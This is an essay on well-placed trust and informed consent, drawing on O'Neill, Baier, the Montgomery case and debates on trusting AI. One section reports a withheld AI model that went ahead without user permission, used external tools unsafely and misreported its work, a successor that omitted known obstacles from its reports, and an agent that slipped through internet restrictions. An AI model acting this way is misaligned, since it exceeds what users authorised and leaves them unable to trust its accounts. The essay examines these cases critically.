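# Well-placed trust: understanding what is proposed and being able to refuse it

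## Where the standard comes from and what its terms mean

Well-placed trust meets some standard of good judgement, unlike trust given blindly or to the wrong party. One demanding standard comes from medical ethics. In *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics*, O'Neill (2002) wrote that the only well-placed trust is "given by those who understand what is proposed" and who are "in a position ..." based on that understanding.

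The sentence contains two conditions. The understanding condition requires the person who trusts to understand the proposal, which in medicine usually means a treatment and its terms (what the doctor will do, what it is for, and what may go wrong). The refusal condition requires that she also be able to use that understanding to turn the proposal down or choose something else. A patient strapped to the table may follow every word of the explanation but can't act on it. If she is free to leave but doesn't know what is in the syringe, she has no basis for deciding whether to stay.

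Onora O'Neill, a philosopher known for her work on Kant, first presented this material as the Gifford Lectures in Edinburgh in February and March 2001. In her abstract, published in the University of Edinburgh's *Dr Onora O'Neill FBA*, she observed that distrust of doctors and scientists seemed to be growing even though patients had gained rights and autonomy. Patients might need still more autonomy, or a questionable idea of autonomy might be making the distrust worse. O'Neill leaned towards the second explanation. Her sentence about the standard describes what other people had concluded, and she went on to doubt it.

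### What the critics of the old doctor wanted

The sentence is in section 1.5 of the book, where O'Neill retells a long argument about doctors. In the traditional picture, an oath and professional integrity bind doctors to act in their patients' best interests, and a doctor who fails to do so risks disgrace. The doctor is paid, but the relationship is supposed to matter more than the money.

Critics had been attacking this picture for years. They said that doctors had more knowledge and power than patients, and that bad doctors had many chances to abuse both. In their view, the relationship passed for one of trust only because people took paternalism for granted, assuming that doctors decide for the patient's good and patients depend on them.

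These critics could accept that patients trusted their doctors, but they denied that the trust was reasonable. In their view, patients were much like small children, who trust their parents because they cannot yet tell when trust is deserved and have nobody else to turn to. The sentence addresses both problems. Explaining what is proposed helps patients judge whether trust is deserved, and being able to refuse gives them an alternative.

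O'Neill is reporting other people's view in this sentence, though read alone it looks like her own because it has no "they said" in it. She introduces the passage as the one point of agreement in the early years of medical ethics, and she calls the models of doctor and patient that came out of it "supposedly better". A few pages later she explains why she thinks the reform had delivered less than its supporters claimed.

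The word "only" makes the two conditions necessary but not sufficient. Trust that lacks either is not well placed, but a patient may understand an operation perfectly, be free to refuse it, and still trust an incompetent surgeon.

### From Nuremberg to the consulting room

In practice, the remedy is informed consent, which is permission from someone who has heard what is proposed, has understood it and is free to refuse. Informed consent was not always central to medicine. Doctors traditionally had duties to avoid harm and to do good, and they could believe they had met both without asking the patient's permission.

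Research on human subjects changed this first. After the Second World War an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried Karl Brandt and other defendants, most of them doctors, over experiments on prisoners, and *The Nuremberg Code* of 1947 came out of that trial. Its first principle makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential" and then spells out what that takes. The subject must have the legal capacity to consent. He must have "free power of choice", with no force, fraud, deceit, duress or overreaching behind his answer. And he must know and comprehend enough to make "an understanding and enlightened decision", which means that the experimenter has to tell him beforehand about the nature, length and purpose of the experiment and the methods it will use. Both of the conditions in O'Neill's sentence are already here, more than fifty years earlier. (O'Neill gives the principle as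 "voluntary, competent, informed and comprehensive", in quotation marks. That is a fair gloss, but the phrase is not in the Code.)

The Code was about experiments, though. O'Neill writes that people came to see consent as central to clinical practice only later, and she credits this partly to legal developments, especially in the United States. Extending consent to treatment was a bigger step than it looks, because a sick person who declines treatment stays sick, while a healthy volunteer can usually decline an experiment and be no worse off.

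Doctors who must inform their patients need a standard for how much to tell them. Lecture slides from the Society of Apothecaries (2023), a London medical body, describe a move away from a standard based on the doctor's view. Under that professional standard, which English lawyers call *Bolam* after a court case, a doctor had to meet the standard of a reasonable doctor. The later standard is based on what a reasonable or prudent person would want to know. The slides call informed consent the pillar of modern clinical practice, but they also include an example of consent that may be poorly informed. Some countries presume that residents agree to donate their organs after death unless they opt out. Silence can count as consent only if residents know that it will, and in a European survey cited in the slides, only 28 per cent of people knew their own country's rules on donation.

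Consent never covered all of medicine either. O'Neill points out that public health measures apply to everyone at once, and that some patients cannot consent to anything.

### One picture, four readings

O'Neill illustrates her doubts with a stock image of a doctor and a patient at a desk, which appears in the front matter of *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics* with the caption "Patient and doctor: the ritual of informed consent". She reads the image in four different ways in section 1.5 and the section after it.

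An unsuspecting viewer sees traditional trust. Two people sit face to face in a private office, and the patient has come to someone who has a professional duty to act for his good.

A viewer who has listened to the critics sees domination. The white coat and the intimidating office are now signs of the doctor's authority, and the patient looks too anxious and discontented to be in a relationship of trust.

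The optimist believes that the reforms have worked, and sees the patient as a professional too. He wears a suit and sits at the desk like an equal. He has heard a full explanation and is deciding whether to sign the consent form in front of him. In this view, trust and autonomy go together. O'Neill quotes a writer who called the signing "the modern clinical ritual of trust".

The last viewer notices that the doctor's finger is pointing to where the patient must sign. The doctor has set out the options and is now telling the patient what to do, while assuring him that he is an equal partner who is freely consenting, and his pained expression suggests that he knows better. Even the gold-lettered books on the shelves look as if they were bought by the yard. On this reading, the scene is a "simulacrum" of both autonomy and trust, an imitation without the substance.

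The exercise has a serious point because the image is the same in each reading. A patient holding a pen over a form looks the same whether or not he understood the explanation and could have said no. Checking whether those two conditions hold therefore requires information that is not in the paperwork.

O'Neill had some sympathy with the suspicious viewer. She reports the charge, from sociologists of medicine, that "patient autonomy" amounts to a right to accept what is offered or go without, but adds that rights to refuse are of great value because they protect patients from coerced treatment. She also thought the reforms had drawbacks. The modern patient meets teams of strangers who hold a great deal of confidential information about him and work for institutions whose workings he cannot see. The modern doctor works under codes, audits and the threat of lawsuits. In theory this regulation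 gives the patient a new reason to trust strangers, but O'Neill suspected that he may notice the loss of a familiar face more than any gain in autonomy.

O'Neill's deeper doubt was about autonomy itself. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin had listed about a dozen things that writers mean by the word, and in medical ethics it had mostly come to mean independence. But independence is good in some settings and bad in others. Alcibiades, the Athenian general, was very independent and betrayed everybody who trusted him. O'Neill also recalls a student of hers who ran naked across Broadway with a group of men and said afterwards that she had finally proved she was autonomous, though O'Neill wondered whether she had just gone along with the men. Trust does best among people who have ties and obligations to one another, so consent is an odd foundation for trust if its whole point is to make patients more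 independent.

Despite all this, O'Neill kept informed consent. Thomas, in a review of *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics*, describes how she replaces independence with an idea of autonomy drawn from Kant, which supports general duties not to coerce or deceive. He found the argument for it rather quick and thought it would not convince readers who had resisted her earlier books. Her practical conclusions are less radical than her theory. In her preface, she counts requirements to seek informed consent among the obligations she is defending, and says that the devotees of individual autonomy were right to stress them. Stirrat and Gill (2005), in *Autonomy in medical ethics after O'Neill*, follow her in rejecting individual autonomy as a starting point for medical ethics, but still ask that patients have sufficient and understandable information. So a person can reject the usual reason for the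 standard and still accept much of what it demands.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform. People rely on alarm clocks, bridges and the habits of their neighbours, and they can do so without believing they are owed anything. Trust is usually reliance with something added, and philosophers have argued for forty years about what that is.

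The best-known example of the difference between trust and reliance comes from *Trust and Antitrust*, a 1986 article in which Baier complained of a "strange silence" about trust among moral philosophers. Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were only relying on him. People who trust someone can be let down or even betrayed. A working definition of trust is therefore relying on another party to do something, without a guarantee, in a way that leaves one open to being let down or betrayed.

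The definition includes "without a guarantee" because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains at the outset, we would have no need to trust people if we had a guarantee that they would come through for us. Suppose a buyer pays into an account that releases the money only when the goods arrive. She no longer has to trust the seller with her money, but she does have to trust whoever runs the account. Most guarantees move the trust to someone else in this way. Close supervision also takes the place of trust, since the more a person monitors and restricts someone, the less she is trusting him.

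A good record cannot take the place of a guarantee, because it is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. People do trust those who have a poor record or none at all. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, parents lend the car to a teenager who may well misuse it, hoping that being trusted will make him more responsible. The encyclopedia treats this as an unusual kind of trust, and not everyone would be comfortable relying heavily on the example. A record can also support firm predictions without any trust, as Kant's excellent record did for his neighbours. Similarly, a shopper who knows that a store has never sold tainted food may not trust the store, if they think this is entirely due to the security guards.

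Trust is a person's attitude toward another party, and trustworthiness is that party's honesty, competence and reliability in the matter at hand. Someone can be trustworthy in one matter and not in another. An honest accountant may be bad at giving directions, so a sensible person trusts her with the accounts but uses a map to get around.

People often confuse trust with trustworthiness, and opinion polls encourage the confusion. O'Neill's lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* cites a 2007 British poll in which 90 per cent of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18 per cent said the same of journalists. The poll is evidence of people's attitudes, but it does not show which doctors tell the truth or give anyone a reason to believe a particular one. Advertisers also treat trust as evidence of trustworthiness when they suggest that 50,000 people who buy a biscuit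 cannot be wrong, and O'Neill replies that they can be.

### Good will, and the doctor who dislikes his patient

According to Baier, trust is open to betrayal because trusting someone means depending on her good will towards you, and not merely on her habits, fear or greed. After a poisoning scandal, customers may keep buying from the local shop because they expect the owner to protect his profits, which is reliance without trust. They trust him again if they also count on him to want them unharmed.

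Baier's first approximation of trust was "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". She thought of it as a three-place relation, in which one person trusts another with something valuable, such as a child or a secret, and leaves her some discretion in looking after it. That discretion has limits. A babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple, and paints it, has failed as a babysitter however kindly he meant it.

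The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts O'Neill among the critics who reply that people can trust without presuming good will, as they arguably do with strangers. A patient may even know that his doctor dislikes him and still trust the doctor to treat him properly. If so, Baier's account is incomplete.

How serious this objection is depends on what "good will" means, and Baier was not very strict about it. If good will is warmth or personal liking, the objection succeeds, since plenty of patients trust brusque surgeons and plenty of passengers trust pilots who have never heard of them. But Baier allowed that the good will might be minimal, and a doctor who finds a patient unbearable may still want him to recover. Her defenders can widen the term further to include conscientiousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Karen Jones once did this, but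 later worried that the wider term meant little more than "some positive motive". Her worry seems right, because if the doctor's professional conscience counts as good will towards a man she cannot stand, the term no longer explains anything.

The case of the doctor suggests that trust doesn't require relying on someone's good will. Such reliance doesn't seem to be enough for trust either, since a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will, and nobody would say that he trusts her.

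Later philosophers have tried to explain betrayal in other ways. Katherine Hawley, whose proposal the encyclopedia also sets out, proposes that to trust someone is to believe that she has a commitment to do something and to rely on her to do it, whatever her motive. This explains why the disliked patient has a grievance that Kant's neighbours never had if the doctor neglects him because he annoys her: she took on a commitment along with the job. Hawley's account has its own counterexamples, and the field has not settled on a theory. For judging whether trust is well placed, it may be enough that the trusted party owes something and can fail to deliver it, whatever the motive.

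Baier's test for trust differs from the consent standard. She asked whether a relationship of trust would survive if each side knew what the other was relying on. For example, a husband might leave the children in his wife's care and count on her fear of losing them to keep her dutiful. His trust may be sensible, given what he knows, but it is rotten, because once she realises that he is counting on her fear, she has a reason to work against him. Trust that rests on love or professional pride normally survives the same discovery. The test does not require anyone to spell out a proposal or sign anything. Baier thought that many kinds of trust begin unspoken and without a choice, and would not serve their purpose if they covered only what a contract can spell out. She admitted that the test suits longer relationships better than brief encounters between strangers.

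### Two senses of "well placed"

The phrase "well placed" can mean that a person judged sensibly on the evidence she had when she gave her trust, or that the party she trusted deserved it. Much confusion about trust comes from mixing up these two meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the first kind of trust "justified" and the second "well-grounded", and notes that justified trust reduces the danger of trusting while well-grounded trust removes it.

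Suppose a woman needs knee surgery. She reads up on the procedure, asks about the risks, gets a second opinion on whether she needs it, and checks that the surgeon is on the medical register. He is, but only because he forged his qualifications well enough to fool the people who keep it, so she has reasonably trusted a fraud.

The old-fashioned patient the critics had in mind has no idea what his doctor is going to do, would never think of asking, and signs where he is told to. His doctor happens to be skilled, honest and devoted to her patients, and he recovers completely. He trusted someone who deserved it, but he had no better grounds for that trust than a child has.

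The fraudulent surgeon illustrates a wider problem. O'Neill observes in the audit lecture that untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness, because claims that anyone could see through would fail. Dishonest people therefore put effort into looking like a sensible choice. Her example is Bernard Madoff, the financier who stole billions that professionals and amateurs had entrusted to him. Their trust was misplaced in the sense that he did not deserve it. Whether it was also foolish depends on what each of them could have found out, which may differ between a pension fund and a retired dentist.

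Mistrust can also be misplaced, when people refuse to trust something that deserves it. O'Neill gives the example of parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they mistakenly believed it was more dangerous than measles. Their refusal exposed their own and other people's children to the disease.

The standard in O'Neill's sentence is mostly about how trust is given. It covers what the person who trusts understands and whether she can refuse, but not the honesty or skill of the person she is trusting. When O'Neill writes for herself, she tends to start with the trustworthiness of the person being trusted. "Trustworthiness is more important than trust," she said in the Holberg Prize's *What ought we do?*, an interview with her as the prize's 2017 laureate, and she described the difficulty as directing trust to the trustworthy and mistrust to the untrustworthy. In the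 audit lecture she connects the two senses of well-placed trust through evidence, saying that people can place trust intelligently only if they can judge the honesty, competence, reliability and motivation of those they are thinking of trusting.

Understanding a proposal does not provide that evidence. The woman with the bad knee could have learned in detail how the operation works without finding out that her surgeon had never qualified.

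## Identify what is proposed and who proposes it

The woman with the bad knee knew which operation she was agreeing to, but she was wrong about the man who would perform it. A mistake about any part of an act of trust can make the trust misplaced, so the first step in judging one is to write out all its parts. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the philosophical debate, uses the form "x trusts y to do z". It helps to add the terms, such as what y may do along the way, who else will see the results, and who must fix things if they go wrong.

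People often get z wrong. Durán and Pozzi mention doctors who prescribe antibiotics for a common cold because they fear breaching their patients' trust. The philosopher Philip Nickel calls the trust in this example misplaced, because willingness to prescribe antibiotics for a cold is not a measure of a doctor's trustworthiness. The patient may have an excellent doctor, but she is wrong to count on that doctor for something an excellent doctor wouldn't do.

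The question "Do you trust AI?" is hard to answer for a similar reason. It specifies x and gives a rough idea of y, but leaves out z and the terms.

### Consent attaches to a description

A person consents to a proposal as somebody has described it to her. O'Neill (2001) built her case against relying too heavily on consent around this fact in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*. She argued that consent is a propositional attitude, meaning a state of mind directed at a statement, like belief or hope. Consent to a proposal under one description therefore does not automatically carry over to other descriptions of the same event.

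Oedipus is a familiar illustration. He agreed to marry Jocasta, and Jocasta was his mother, but he never agreed to marry his mother. Kissing works differently: if Oedipus kissed Jocasta then he kissed his mother, whatever he believed about her. Philosophers call contexts like agreeing "referentially opaque", because swapping one name for another name of the same person can turn a true sentence into a false one. (The term has nothing to do with whether anyone can see inside a machine.)

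O'Neill thinks consent falls short even when the description is true and nobody has held anything back. Consent to a proposal does not automatically extend to its logical implications, causal consequences, or more specific details. For example, she thinks a patient who agrees to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean has not consented to receiving the bad news.

Suppose a man has a tumour removed from his bowel and signs a form that lets the hospital keep a piece of it for research into why such tumours come back. Six years later, another team in the same building wants to know whether heavy drinking runs in families. They find the stored samples, with medical records attached, and sequence his. The form was accurate when he signed it, but he agreed only to research on tumours and might well have refused to take part in a study of heavy drinking.

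If the man has an identical twin, whatever the team learns about his inherited genes is also true of his brother's. Neither of them agreed to have the brother tested. The results might also reach an insurer who raises the man's premiums. That would be a consequence of giving the tissue, but he never agreed to it.

The hospital could have used a form that covered "any medical research", which would have included the drinking study. O'Neill calls the most general kind of consent "minimally informed". A broad description covers many studies by leaving out the details that would help someone decide about a particular one. The hospital could instead claim that the man tacitly consented because he never objected. O'Neill replies that this reasoning would count every failure to protest as consent, including by people who didn't notice what was going on or were afraid to complain.

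Her argument can look too strong. Patients who agree to an appendix operation don't agree to the angle of the cut, yet nobody thinks the surgeon has wronged them. The best reply is probably that they agreed to the operation and knowingly left details such as the angle to the surgeon's discretion. The man with the tumour granted no discretion that would cover a study of drinking, just as the parents in Baier's example let the babysitter use his judgement about the children but not about the colour of the nursery. So people can agree to more than they can picture in detail, provided they know roughly what they are leaving to someone else. O'Neill herself concludes that people give proper consent to "rather little", and that consent can therefore justify rather little.

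The same problem arises with AI. Suppose a doctor asks a patient whether software can take the notes, and the patient agrees. The software sends a recording of the appointment to a company, which now holds what she said about her marriage. The software also writes a summary with a mistake in it, and another doctor later acts on the mistake. A year later, the company uses its stored recordings to train a new product. The doctor's description was true, but the patient agreed only to software taking the notes.

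### Four proposals called "using AI"

"Using AI" is about as vague as "research". A man who finds an odd mole on his back might use AI in at least four ways, and he would be agreeing to something different in each case.

He could show a chatbot a photograph of a mole and accept its answer that the mole looks harmless. He would be accepting a claim, and he would still decide what to do about it. Somebody would have to tell him that the answer came from an AI system without a doctor's involvement, whether anyone had tested the system on skin, and what information it had. A single photograph doesn't show whether the mole has grown. He would also need to know roughly how often such answers are wrong, and what happens to the photograph.

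He could instead visit a dermatologist who runs the photograph through a classifier and then tells him that the mole is harmless. He would then be accepting a professional's judgement, and she would have to tell him that she used a system, what she used it for, and whether she reached a view of her own. The last point is easy to leave out. Durán and Pozzi describe a theory from Ferrario and colleagues in which a doctor checks a system's recommendations, finds them reliable, and eventually stops checking. "My doctor uses AI to help her" is true both before and after she stops, but the patient goes from getting two opinions to getting mostly the system's opinion, delivered by a doctor.

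The clinic might also use software that scores the photograph and puts him in a twelve-week queue before anyone has looked at it. This is an automated decision, and quite possibly nobody asked him to accept it. He would need to be able to find out that software made the decision, what information it used, what depended on the score, and who could review his case.

Durán and Pozzi give the example of NarxCare, a system widely used in the United States that produces a score predicting how likely a patient is to misuse pain medication or become addicted to it. Because of this score, a doctor may be less likely to believe a patient's account of her pain. The patient is then the y as well as the x in "x trusts y", because the doctor is also deciding whether to trust her, partly on the basis of a number she may not know about.

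Finally, the man could ask an AI agent to get his mole examined. An agent is a system that uses tools to carry out a series of actions, so it might find a clinic, fill in the questionnaire, forward his medical records, pay the deposit and move a work meeting. Before delegating this, he would need to know which accounts and files the agent could open, how much it could spend and what it could send in his name. He would also need to know when it would check with him first, which steps he could undo, and how he would find out what it had done.

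A single product can offer several of these things. Someone may use a chat window to ask questions in the morning and to book flights in the afternoon, without much sense of having agreed to anything new.

### Agreeing to actions that nobody can list

Somebody can describe a single result, such as an answer, a diagnosis or a place in a queue, before the person accepts it. But an agent's actions depend on what it comes across, so neither the user nor the developer can list them all beforehand. If the clinic's website is down, the agent might try a different clinic, log in to the man's hospital account to look for a referral, or email his sister because she is a nurse. Each is a way to get the mole checked, but he might be happy with the first and furious about the last.

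O'Neill faced a similar difficulty with genetic databases, whose future uses nobody could describe to the people providing the data. She suggested separating public consent to a whole system for collecting and using data from individual consent to particular acts within it. The deCODE project in Iceland used such a process, although the public consent stage drew criticism. For an agent, the equivalent would be to agree on the rules it must follow without specifying its individual actions.

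Developers already write rules like this. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI advises businesses and programmers who build on that model to specify the outcome they want and the decisions that need the user's input. Its suggested instructions tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, keep working, and state what it assumed. They also tell it to stop and ask if the scope of the task changes significantly, something blocks it, or the user has to make a decision, and to check before doing anything irreversible or destructive.

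The man with the mole could understand and accept these rules without knowing which situations will come up. But the agent has to judge what counts as a big change and what counts as reversible. Forwarding his medical records may look like a routine step, but it can't be undone once the clinic has read them. The rules also appear in a guide for developers, so he may never see them. And they are of little use to him if the agent doesn't reliably follow them.

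In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of that last problem. It had planned to release the model in October, and the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* adds that it was due to appear in ChatGPT and Codex, where many people could have given it tasks.

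*OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Indian newspaper Mint, gives the fullest account. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. One was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". In internal tests, the model would go ahead with a task without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes turned to external tools and services even when that might be unsafe. The other was deception. The model wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done.

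These faults are worse in combination. If an agent oversteps but reports it honestly, the user learns that it did something she had not agreed to, and she can complain or stop using it. If the agent also gives her a false account, she will believe that it did what she asked, so she will trust it again.

Jain said there was a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding what OpenAI calls laziness, where a model gives up once it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. Developers can't solve the scope problem by making an agent ask about everything, because the user would then be back to approving one described action at a time, which is safer but saves her very little work.

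The evidence is limited because it comes from the company itself and the Journal's report gives no figures for how often the model overstepped or misreported. Companies rarely invent faults in products they are about to sell, but OpenAI was also calling for slower development at the time and stood to gain from looking careful. The decision was separate from a pause in training that OpenAI had announced the week before, after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions. OpenAI said the pause did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra.

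Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi quotes OpenAI's summary of its safety tests. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want from it, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. An agent with this fault could tell the man that his appointment is booked without mentioning that the clinic still hasn't received his referral.

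### Whether an AI system can be trusted or only relied on

So far the agent has stood in for y, the party that someone trusts. Many philosophers think that no AI system can be y, and that people can only rely on one, as they rely on a car. Durán and Pozzi point out that it would be odd to demand an apology from a car that doesn't start.

O'Neill gives a reason for drawing the line here, though she was discussing environmental ethics, not machines. She argues that ethical claims need an audience who can understand them, accept or reject them, and choose whether to act on them. If she is right, natural processes can't have obligations, so a river has no obligation to flood a farmer's fields, even if he relies on it to do so every spring.

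Mark Ryan reached a similar conclusion about AI in 2020. As Durán and Pozzi explain, he considered three theories of trust. An affective theory requires the trusted party to be favourably moved by the other person's trust and to have that person's interests at heart. A normative theory requires the trusted party to be able to bear responsibility and take the blame for a breach. Ryan thinks AI systems meet neither requirement. A rational-choice theory requires only a sensible calculation that the other party will perform. An AI system could meet that requirement, as could Kant with his regular habits. Ryan regards this as mere reliance and would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI", or drop the phrase.

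Word choice may have practical effects. Durán and Pozzi also cite Joanna Bryson, who warns that companies will try to evade liability by blaming their systems' supposed autonomy. A customer who already thinks of the system as the party she trusted will find that excuse easier to believe.

Philosophers who defend trust in AI usually require less of the trusted party. Starke and colleagues attribute a minimal form of agency to AI systems and compare them to the Berlin key, which cannot come out of the lock until the door is locked. The key helps make people lock up, so on this view it is an agent in a weak sense. The comparison is risky for their case, because it is hard to imagine anyone feeling betrayed by a key.

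Lewis and Marsh take a functionalist view, focusing on how a system functions and how others perceive and reason about it. They think that refusing to attribute any agency or intentions to AI is unjustified human exceptionalism. They link a system's ability to betray people to its purpose and the possibility of deception. Durán and Pozzi doubt that any of these minimal forms of agency is enough to make a system responsible for what it does.

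Ferrario and colleagues avoid the question of agency by locating the difference between trust and reliance in the person who trusts. They say a doctor has "simple trust" in a system once she is ready to rely on it without monitoring it. Durán and Pozzi ask why this is more than reliance, which is a fair question, since most people rely on the floor without monitoring it.

Nickel's discretionary account, from 2022, seems more promising. He thinks trust involves giving another entity limited authority and expecting both that it will perform and that it ought to. For example, a doctor might let a system estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery. The system is designed for that job, so she can say it ought to do it properly. But its designers and developers are the ones obliged to make sure it does, and she trusts them "through" the system. Nickel was writing about medical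 software, but giving limited authority is also a good description of what people do when they delegate to an agent.

Durán and Pozzi object that Nickel leaves unclear where the trust lies, since the doctor seems to really be trusting the humans. Margit Sutrop accepts that consequence. She argues that when people talk about trust in AI, they are really talking about trust in the people and institutions that develop, deploy and use it.

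### When the system fails and nobody is at fault

We can compare these views by applying them to a failure that is nobody's fault. Durán and Pozzi imagine a medical AI whose diagnoses generally match those of human oncologists, until it classifies a patient with cancer as healthy. They ask whether doctors may keep relying on the system, but we can also ask whether anyone has betrayed the patient. Suppose the developer tested the system thoroughly and was open about its error rate, the hospital ran a careful trial of its own, and the doctor followed sensible procedures.

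Ryan can say that the hospital relied on a good system and was unlucky, which seems right. The hospital may still owe the patient an explanation, prompt treatment and a search for other cases the system missed, but these are obligations on people, and Ryan need not deny them.

Ferrario and colleagues can also say that the doctor's reliance was reasonable even though it turned out badly. But their theory also implies that if she had simple trust in the system, she had stopped monitoring it, which may be why nobody caught the error.

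The functionalists can say that the system failed at what it was for, but so has a blown light bulb, and there was no hidden purpose or deception in this case to make the failure a betrayal. Their view is more persuasive for a system like GPT-6.1 Astra. If a user's agent gives her a false account of what it did with her records, she will probably feel something closer to betrayal than to annoyance at a broken device. Whether she is right to feel that way depends on whether the system can owe her the truth, and a description of how it functions doesn't settle that.

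In Nickel's account, the doctor was right to think the system ought to have found the cancer. The developers had an obligation to make sure it worked as intended, and they did everything anyone could reasonably ask. So the system failed to meet her expectation although nobody neglected an obligation. This need not be a flaw in the theory, since the same thing happens with human doctors. A careful radiologist who misses a tumour that most of her colleagues would also have missed has not betrayed her patient. Durán and Pozzi are too quick to use misdiagnosis as an example of betrayal, because whether it is one depends largely on how the doctor came to make the mistake.

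Sutrop can say that the patient trusted people who deserved it, and that trust never comes with a guarantee. Durán and Pozzi raise a harder problem for her. Many systems learn and adapt, so their designers may not foresee what they will do. This makes it difficult to blame a designer for a particular error. But somebody decided to release a system whose behaviour was hard to foresee, and somebody else decided to use it on patients. People can judge those decisions even if nobody could have predicted the error.

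The case therefore leaves the dispute open, but people can judge their own trust without settling it. The philosophers who defend trust in AI agree that the system must be reliable, and nobody in the debate has a convincing way to hold the system itself responsible. For most purposes, a person can say that she relies on the system and trusts the people behind it. She then needs to ask whether the system works and whether those people are honest and competent.

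### The developer and the deployer

A system often has at least two organisations behind it. The developer builds it, and the deployer uses it with the people it affects. Durán and Pozzi see no great difficulty in extending trust from individuals to institutions, and give the World Health Organization as an example. The patient in the cancer case dealt only with the hospital, the deployer, and may never have heard of the developer.

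It matters whether a patient is trusting the AI's developer or the hospital, and for what. If the developer tested the system on adults and warned against other uses, but the hospital used it on children anyway, the hospital is at fault. If the developer hid bad test results, which an outside audit might reveal, it deceived both the hospital and the patients. A patient who says only that she trusts "the AI" can't tell these cases apart.

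Patients had a version of this problem before AI. O'Neill repeats a claim that 52 people in an average British hospital had legitimate access to a patient's file. She doubts the figure is very accurate but thinks it dramatises the problem. A patient may believe she is confiding only in her doctor when she is trusting a large part of the hospital with what she says.

With AI, the system can also change while its name stays the same. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI suggests developers revisit some of their old instructions when they move to GPT-6.2 Astra. The model is briefer by default than earlier ones, and it may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. Suppose a customer agreed in October to let a travel company's assistant manage her bookings, and in November the company switches to a new model. The description she agreed to, "our assistant",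 is still accurate, but the assistant may now behave differently when deciding whether to spend her money. The travel company has to judge whether the change is large enough to ask her again, because the developer probably doesn't know she exists.

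## Find out whether the person understands enough

The travel company could email its customer about the new model. She might delete the message, or read "improved assistant" and imagine a friendlier tone. Either way, the company would have a record of telling her but would not know whether she understands that the assistant may now spend her money differently.

Informed consent requires understanding as well as disclosure. According to *Consent as a compositional act*, the account by the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress is often regarded as the traditional one. It starts with disclosure and then moves to comprehension. Hospitals find disclosure much easier to prove, because they can keep a signed form on file but the form doesn't show whether the patient understood it.

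Understanding what will happen is also different from understanding how it works. A woman about to have a caesarean needs to know that a surgeon will cut into her abdomen, how long she may take to recover, and what could go wrong. She doesn't need to know the chemistry of the anaesthetic unless it affects what may happen to her, as it would if she were allergic to one of the drugs. A patient whose doctor uses an AI note-taker doesn't need to know how the software turns speech into text, but she does need to know whether a recording of her voice leaves the building. She can decide about the recording without an explanation of why the model produced one output and not another, which is much harder to give.

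### The risk that Nadine Montgomery didn't hear about

In 1999 Nadine Montgomery was pregnant with her first child. She was just over five feet tall and had insulin-dependent diabetes, which tends to make babies bigger, especially around the shoulders. The shoulders can then be too wide to follow the head out, an emergency called shoulder dystocia that happens to 9 or 10 per cent of diabetic mothers. The UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) records that her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, told her the baby was larger than usual but did not mention this risk.

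McLellan did not mention the risk of shoulder dystocia because she judged the chance of grave harm to the baby to be very small. She also said that most women would ask for a caesarean if she mentioned it, and she thought caesareans were not in mothers' interests. Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan decided against a last scan because the scans seemed to be making Montgomery anxious, and later said that she would have explained the risk if Montgomery had asked about it specifically.

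The baby's shoulder got stuck when half of his head was out. McLellan had never faced this before, and she took 12 minutes to free him. In that time, a blocked umbilical cord deprived him of oxygen, which caused cerebral palsy. Damage to the nerves of his shoulder also paralysed his arm. His mother could have had a planned caesarean if she had asked, and it would have spared him both injuries.

Montgomery had a degree in molecular biology and had worked for a pharmaceutical company, and her mother and sister were both GPs. One case can't show how much patients in general understand, but it is a good reason not to infer understanding from a patient's education.

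### How much is enough

Montgomery sued the health board on her son's behalf, and the Scottish courts rejected her claim twice. They applied the professional standard, under which a doctor may leave out a risk if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same. The board's experts thought McLellan's silence was reasonable, so by that standard McLellan had done nothing wrong. The courts accepted that a doctor must answer specific questions about risk, but the trial judge found that Montgomery had only expressed concern. Requiring specific questions favours patients who already know enough to ask them.

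The UK Supreme Court unanimously allowed her appeal. It held that doctors must take reasonable care to make sure that a patient knows the material risks of the treatment they recommend and any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's situation would probably care about it, or if the doctor knows, or ought to know, that this particular patient probably would.

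The court took the last part of the test from an Australian case, *Rogers v Whitaker*. The treatment in that case carried a risk of blindness in one eye, and the patient was already blind in the other, so she could lose her sight altogether. A doctor who considered only what a typical patient would want to know could miss how much more the risk mattered to her.

The three standards can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same risk. Under the professional standard, Montgomery's doctor, McLellan, could keep quiet because other doctors would have done so. A reasonable patient would want to hear about an emergency that affects almost one in ten women in her position. And Montgomery had told McLellan repeatedly that she was afraid the baby was too big, so McLellan had evidence that the risk would matter to Montgomery, even if it would not have mattered to everyone.

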